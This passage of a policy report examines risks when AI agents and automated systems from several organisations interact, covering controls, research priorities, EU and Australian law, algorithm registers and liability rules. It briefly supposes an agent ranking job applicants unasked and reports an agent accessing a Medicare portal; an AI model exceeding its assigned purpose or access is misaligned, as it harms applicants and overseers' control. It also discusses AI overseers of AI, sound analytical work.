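| Several organisations under agreed rules | The participants or a platform operator | Inspecting, changing or stopping every agent; reading a complete log; testing the whole system alone; reversing a transaction |
| Open environment | Nobody | Reliable identities; compulsory logs and joint tests; an agreed way to settle disputes; a pause that covers everyone |

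A single organisation can give its agents a common message format, require fresh permission before each important action and test all the agents together. It does not need anyone else's agreement to do this, but it may still fail to, as most of the government cases show.

Even a common format can fail when several organisations are involved. In one of the framework's examples, a buyer's agent orders coffee with the quantity "18" and the delivery date "03-07-2026". The buyer means 18 bags on March 7, but the supplier's agent arranges 18 crates for July 3. Both agents fill in and read every field correctly, so the organisations need to agree on what each field means as well as what it is called.

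Mistakes also become harder to reverse. In another example, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on computer servers, then notices that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Amazon's address records disappeared after a similar outdated check, but its engineers could repair them themselves. This company has to ask the seller or go through the marketplace's dispute process. A second check just before the purchase would have prevented this, and a cooling-off period would have given the company time to cancel.

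Agreed rules can restore some of the lost controls. Participants can sign their own parts of a shared log so nobody can secretly change them later, report incidents to one another, and test their agents together before launch. A platform can enforce a shared limit by rationing access. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint is not enough, because an organisation whose agents hold back will lose out to those whose agents do not.

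In open environments, organisations cannot rely on such rules, and often cannot tell who owns the agents they deal with. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners. One owner can use many identities to recommend itself, so even many good reviews may be worthless. The safest choice is to treat every outside agent as potentially hostile and narrowly limit what one's own agents may do. Organisations can also adopt common identity standards, but they cannot make everyone else join.

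A company can move into a less controlled setting without noticing. If it builds a service agent for human customers and one of them sends an AI agent instead, the company's tests no longer cover the system it is running.

The framework is useful for working out who could apply a control, but it does not measure how well the controls work together. Several of its examples are hypothetical, and some of the infrastructure it requires does not exist yet. Its shared rules are most promising against misunderstood signals, which common definitions address, and broken shared limits, which rationing addresses. Correlated failure is harder to prevent because companies may unknowingly use the same model. An agreement can require them to disclose the model, but in an open environment nobody can require this.

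### Missing research

In May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries, including researchers, officials and staff of AI companies, met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They thought controls borrowed from computer security, such as limiting what an agent can access, were more mature than controls for groups of agents. They also noted that audits of whole systems and organisations were still uncommon.

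One priority was to study agents after launch, including when people supervise them less and which safety practices remain effective in real use. This would help show how well short experiments on human review reflect reviewers' daily work. Another was to find ways to verify the AI systems that developers increasingly use to oversee other AI systems. Without such checks, an added AI reviewer may miss the same problems as the systems it reviews.

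The group's practical advice on managing agents covers those that malfunction or that somebody has misused or compromised. It does not cover agents that work as engineered but pursue the wrong goals. The group also cautions that following all of the advice would not rule out harm to people who have no part in running an agent, as is usually the case for benefit recipients.

The participants concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Michigan's agency, for instance, had been advised to have an examiner review MiDAS's decisions, but it launched the system without one.

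## Legal responsibility when a decision is split among systems

People harmed by a chain of systems may find that nobody accepts responsibility. The organisation that supplied the data can say it decided nothing, and the company that calculated a score can say its customer chose how to use it. The software firm can say it built what the customer ordered, and the debt collector can say it enforced somebody else's decision. These statements can all be true and leave the victim with nobody to sue. Michigan's officials and contractors made several of these arguments in Cahoo v. SAS.

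### Many hands

Philosophers call this the problem of *many hands*. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible, even if the outcome is clearly wrong. Dennis Thompson wrote about it in a 1980 article on public officials, listed in the bibliography of *The Problem of Many Hands*.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computing in 1996, describing it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) updates the four barriers for machine learning and argues that society is just as vulnerable as before and has more at stake.

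In 2023 Cobbe, Veale and Singh wrote about the same problem among separate organisations linked by flows of data, which they called an algorithmic supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites their work on how responsibility spreads across many organisations as systems become more modular. It adds that researchers have documented relatively little about who supplies whom.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why a company at the end of such a chain may not know about a risk. A supplier may know about the risk and keep it confidential, or may not know it has created one. The risk may also come from the way several suppliers' technologies interact, and appear only when someone uses them together. A law that forces suppliers to disclose what they know can address secrecy, but not risks that no supplier has noticed.

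### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and gives the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

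The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU found that the score met all three conditions for such a decision:

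1. There must be a decision. The judges read this word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation about someone's creditworthiness.
2. It must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically.
3. It must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

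Producing a score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The lender cannot change this just by having an employee sign the refusal, because the score has already largely determined the outcome.

A narrower reading would have left OQ unable to get the explanation she was entitled to. Only the bank would have made a decision, so SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain its method under the rules on automated decisions. The bank might have had that duty, but it generally did not know the method.

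The ruling also means that the GDPR prohibits such scoring unless the score is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it and protects the people affected. These protections include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then returned to the Wiesbaden court to determine whether German law provided an exception. The judges there had already expressed doubts, because the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their production.

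### Longer chains

Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, noted that the CJEU relied heavily on the Wiesbaden court's description of what lenders did. That leaves open what happens when a lender uses several scores.

Suppose a bank averages scores from five agencies and automatically refuses anyone below 50. Four agencies give an applicant 55 and the fifth gives 20:

(4 × 55 + 20) ÷ 5 = 48

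The fifth score led to the refusal, because a score of 30 would have raised the average to 50. But a low score from one agency does not usually lead to a refusal, so a court might find that the bank did not draw strongly on any one score. The bank would then be the only one making an automated decision, and it still couldn't explain how the fifth agency had reached 20. Averaging five scores would therefore reopen the gap that the CJEU closed for decisions based on a single score.

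Article 22 also offers little protection when a signal changes meaning between two offices. A Dutch caseworker ticked the "1x1" box by hand, so the tick was not an automated decision, regardless of how the debt collectors later interpreted it. Other parts of the GDPR require accurate data, but the tick was accurate for the caseworker's purpose.

The CJEU later strengthened the right to an explanation in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (February 27, 2025), holding that people are entitled to a genuine explanation of the logic and result of an automated decision. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a company can't satisfy this by handing over a complex description of its algorithm. The Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on such explanations in April 2026.

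### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides most duties between the *provider*, which develops an AI system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment or medical devices. The provider of such a system must assess it against the Act's requirements, document it and monitor it after release. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs and assign competent people to oversee it.

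Under the amended text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company becomes a provider, even if it built nothing, when it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns another system to a high-risk use. The original provider must then share technical documents and known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Providers must also have written agreements with their component suppliers, except suppliers of most free and open-source tools.

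A 2026 amendment known as the AI Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| August 2, 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most remaining rules |
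| December 2, 2026 | Bans added by the AI Omnibus, and transparency rules for some older systems that generate content |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit assessment |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The delay was partly due to late technical standards. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. The wider package's proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation when the AI Omnibus took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

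### Four hospital systems that each pass

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives an example of separately approved systems that affect one another. A hospital uses systems from four vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and System B uses that estimate to advise on anaesthesia. System C monitors patients afterwards and sets its alarm according to A's estimate. System D uses C's results to help allocate beds.

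A's vendor then releases a routine update that makes A's estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor had declared such updates in advance, so this one probably doesn't count as a substantial modification. But B and C may now receive estimates outside the range their vendors validated them for.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that C treats a patient as high-risk if A estimates their risk at 10 percent or more. C alerts staff when a high-risk patient's heart rate passes 110 and when anyone else's passes 130. Before the update, A estimates an elderly patient's risk at 12 percent. After the update, it gives a more accurate estimate of 8 percent. If the patient's heart rate reaches 120, C would have alerted staff before the update but now does not. C's vendor chose the 10 percent cutoff using A's old estimates, so the more accurate estimate made C less safe.

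One duty in the Act deals directly with this problem. *Article 72* (AI Act Service Desk) requires the provider of a high-risk system to analyse, "where relevant", how the system interacts with other AI systems. According to *Recital 155* (AI Act Service Desk), an explanatory passage in the Act, this analysis also covers other devices and software. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by September 2, 2027.

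The duty is still narrow, because each vendor has to monitor only its own system after release, using data that the hospital may provide, and nobody has to test all four together beforehand. It is also unclear whether connecting approved systems makes the hospital a provider. Schnurr concludes that when the risk comes from several systems interacting, it is uncertain how to apply the rules on modification and how to allocate responsibility. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or advised on the series of papers but are not responsible for its contents.

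AI agents create another difficulty because the Act assigns duties according to the purpose someone chose for a system. A company may give its staff a general-purpose agent that starts ranking job applicants without being told to, so nobody chose hiring as its purpose. Simpler systems may fall outside the Act altogether. The Act probably does not count Robodebt's averaging or MiDAS's logic trees as AI, because they followed fixed rules written by people.

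### Australia after Robodebt

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a legal framework for automated government decisions and a body to audit them. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government said it would consider both. More than three years after the commission's report, parliament has not enacted a general framework.

Australian law authorises automated decisions one statute at a time. In *Use of automated decision making by government*, the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 such authorisations, only some of which contained safeguards. A public consultation on a consistent framework ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, states that a computer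 system needs express authority in legislation to make an administrative decision.

By then a new dispute had begun over a tool that decides how much funding older people receive for care, which the government made compulsory in November 2025. Human assessors entered the information but could not overrule the result, and some people whose health had worsened received a lower classification. The department received 834 requests for internal review, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The Senate passed a bill to let assessors use their judgment again, and in July 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of developing a general framework.

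On September 7, 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on automated decision-making. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she argued that the government's eventual fix for aged care covered only "clearly incorrect" results. Her bill would require agencies to assess risks in advance, explain automated decisions to the people affected, and let staff override high-risk systems. It would also create a public register and give the Ombudsman power to audit, according to *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary from OPAX, a site that tracks parliament. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* describes the bill as carrying out two of the royal commission's recommendations. By late November, the bill had not gone beyond its second-reading stage. That month the government proposed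 an AI safety regulator after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

A rule requiring authority for automation might not have helped Robodebt's victims, because parliament could have allowed a computer to decide without noticing the averaging. Letting staff override the system would have achieved little, because they did not have the payslips either. An explanation would probably have helped more. Telling people "we divided your yearly pay by 26" would have shown many of them exactly what was wrong.

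### A register of algorithms

Chiodo and Müller (2025), in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, want regulators to deal with interactions directly. By a "collision" they mean a harmful interaction between systems that may be unaware of each other, such as the two booksellers' programs. They propose three measures:

- **A register** of important systems, recording who controls each one, where it operates and how it behaves.
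- **Licences** for people or companies that develop or deploy algorithms. Applicants would have to pass a test, and a regulator could revoke the licence of anyone whose work caused harm.
- **Automatic shutoffs** that slow or stop a system when its behaviour suddenly changes.

Chiodo and Müller base their argument for a partial register on the number of possible pairs of systems. N systems form N(N − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so 20 systems form 190 and 1,000 form 499,500. They calculate that if regulators made 10 percent of systems visible, the number of interactions between invisible systems would fall by 19 percent.

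This is correct but overstates the register's usefulness. Both systems would be on the register in only 1 percent of pairs. In another 18 percent, a regulator could see one system but not the other. Seeing one is enough if a safeguard on that system, such as a price ceiling, can protect it. But a regulator would have needed both multipliers to predict the booksellers' spiral. The figures for pairs also leave out harms that require more than two systems, such as five agents exceeding a shared limit on credits.

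Companies may not disclose enough for the register to work. Chiodo and Müller accept that registering every system is infeasible and that most companies would object to revealing trade secrets. SCHUFA would describe its methods only in broad terms, even to the person it had scored. Public bodies can be reluctant too. iTnews reported that Australia's information regulator checked the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so.

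The cost is also disputed. Chiodo and Müller would set the register's thresholds so that large companies bore most of the burden, and they expect licences to be cheap. But they see no strong reason to limit licensing to high-risk work, so many small developers could need a licence. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are already excessive and that the AI Omnibus only postponed the problem. A general licensing scheme would add to those requirements.

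The shutoffs have the best evidence, but Chiodo and Müller's main example is poor. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $460 million in about 45 minutes after a technician failed to copy new code to a server. Chiodo and Müller estimate that the firm's programs traded about $29 million a minute and that a limit of $1 million would have saved it. But a large broker may exceed $1 million in a normal minute, so a workable limit would have to be higher. The loss also came from a faulty component, and installing the code properly would have prevented it. Shutoffs can also interact with each other, as they did when trading firms paused together in the flash crash.

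A register of handoffs between systems might reveal more than a register of the systems themselves. Each entry would state who receives a system's output and what they use it for. In the Dutch case, an entry describing the "1x1" box as a mark of proven fraud would have alerted anyone who knew what the box really meant. The register would still miss links that nobody planned, like the one between the booksellers.

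### Three rules for who pays

Courts can also influence how organisations connect their systems by deciding who compensates the victims. Suppose four companies deal with electricity theft:

- A data firm supplies meter readings. If a meter is offline, it fills the gap with an estimate, which is good enough for billing because a later reading corrects it.
- A scoring firm treats a sudden drop in use as a sign of theft, which works well with real readings.
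- An energy company connects the two and orders a disconnection when the score is high.
- A contractor cuts off the supply.

Low estimates sometimes look like theft, and each year 100 innocent households lose their power. At €2,000 each, the harm comes to €200,000.

Any one of several repairs would prevent all of the harm. The contractor could check every meter on arrival for €120,000 a year, or the energy company could require a real reading before each disconnection for €40,000. The cheapest repair requires both the data firm to label its estimates and the scoring firm to ignore those estimates, at a cost of €10,000 to each firm.

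| Who is liable | What each liable company owes | Repair it has reason to make alone |
|---|---|---|
| The last actor | Contractor: €200,000 | Check every meter for €120,000 |
| Whoever joined the parts | Energy company: €200,000 | Require a real reading for €40,000 |
| All jointly, in equal shares | Each company: €50,000 | Energy company requires a real reading for €40,000 |

Making the last actor liable is simple for victims because they know who cut off their power. But it leads to the most expensive repair and gives the other three no reason to change anything. They could also move the risk onto a small contractor that would go bankrupt before paying.

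If whoever joined the parts is liable, the company that chose the connection has to check it. The energy company could save €20,000 by paying the other two to label and exclude estimates, but only if it learned that some readings were estimates. Its suppliers would have no reason to tell it unless the law required them to. Companies might also avoid liability by selling parts that customers connect themselves.

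Joint liability usually lets a victim collect everything from any one company, which then recovers the others' shares. Victims don't have to prove which part failed, and they still get paid if the contractor goes bankrupt. It also gives the data and scoring firms a reason to cooperate, since each could avoid a €50,000 share of the bill by spending €10,000. But sharing the bill weakens each company's incentive to prevent harm by itself. If requiring a real reading cost €60,000, the energy company would not do it alone to avoid a €50,000 share, even though it would prevent €200,000 in harm.

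The results also depend on how many victims claim. If only a quarter of households claimed, the total bill would be €50,000. The energy company would still make its €40,000 repair if it had to pay the whole bill, but not if its share were €12,500.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* recommends dividing responsibility according to each organisation's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The energy company would then pay the most, and the data firm would pay a smaller share for not disclosing its estimates. This is fairer than equal shares but less predictable, and courts would need evidence of what each company knew.

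When someone deliberately builds a chain of systems, the best simple rule is probably to hold the builder liable and require suppliers to disclose known limits. The AI Act's rules on providers partly do this, though they set regulatory duties rather than compensation. Nobody built the booksellers' programs into a chain, so there was no builder to hold liable, and each program was the last to act in turn. Joint liability would at least have given both owners a reason to set a price ceiling, which would have cost them almost nothing.
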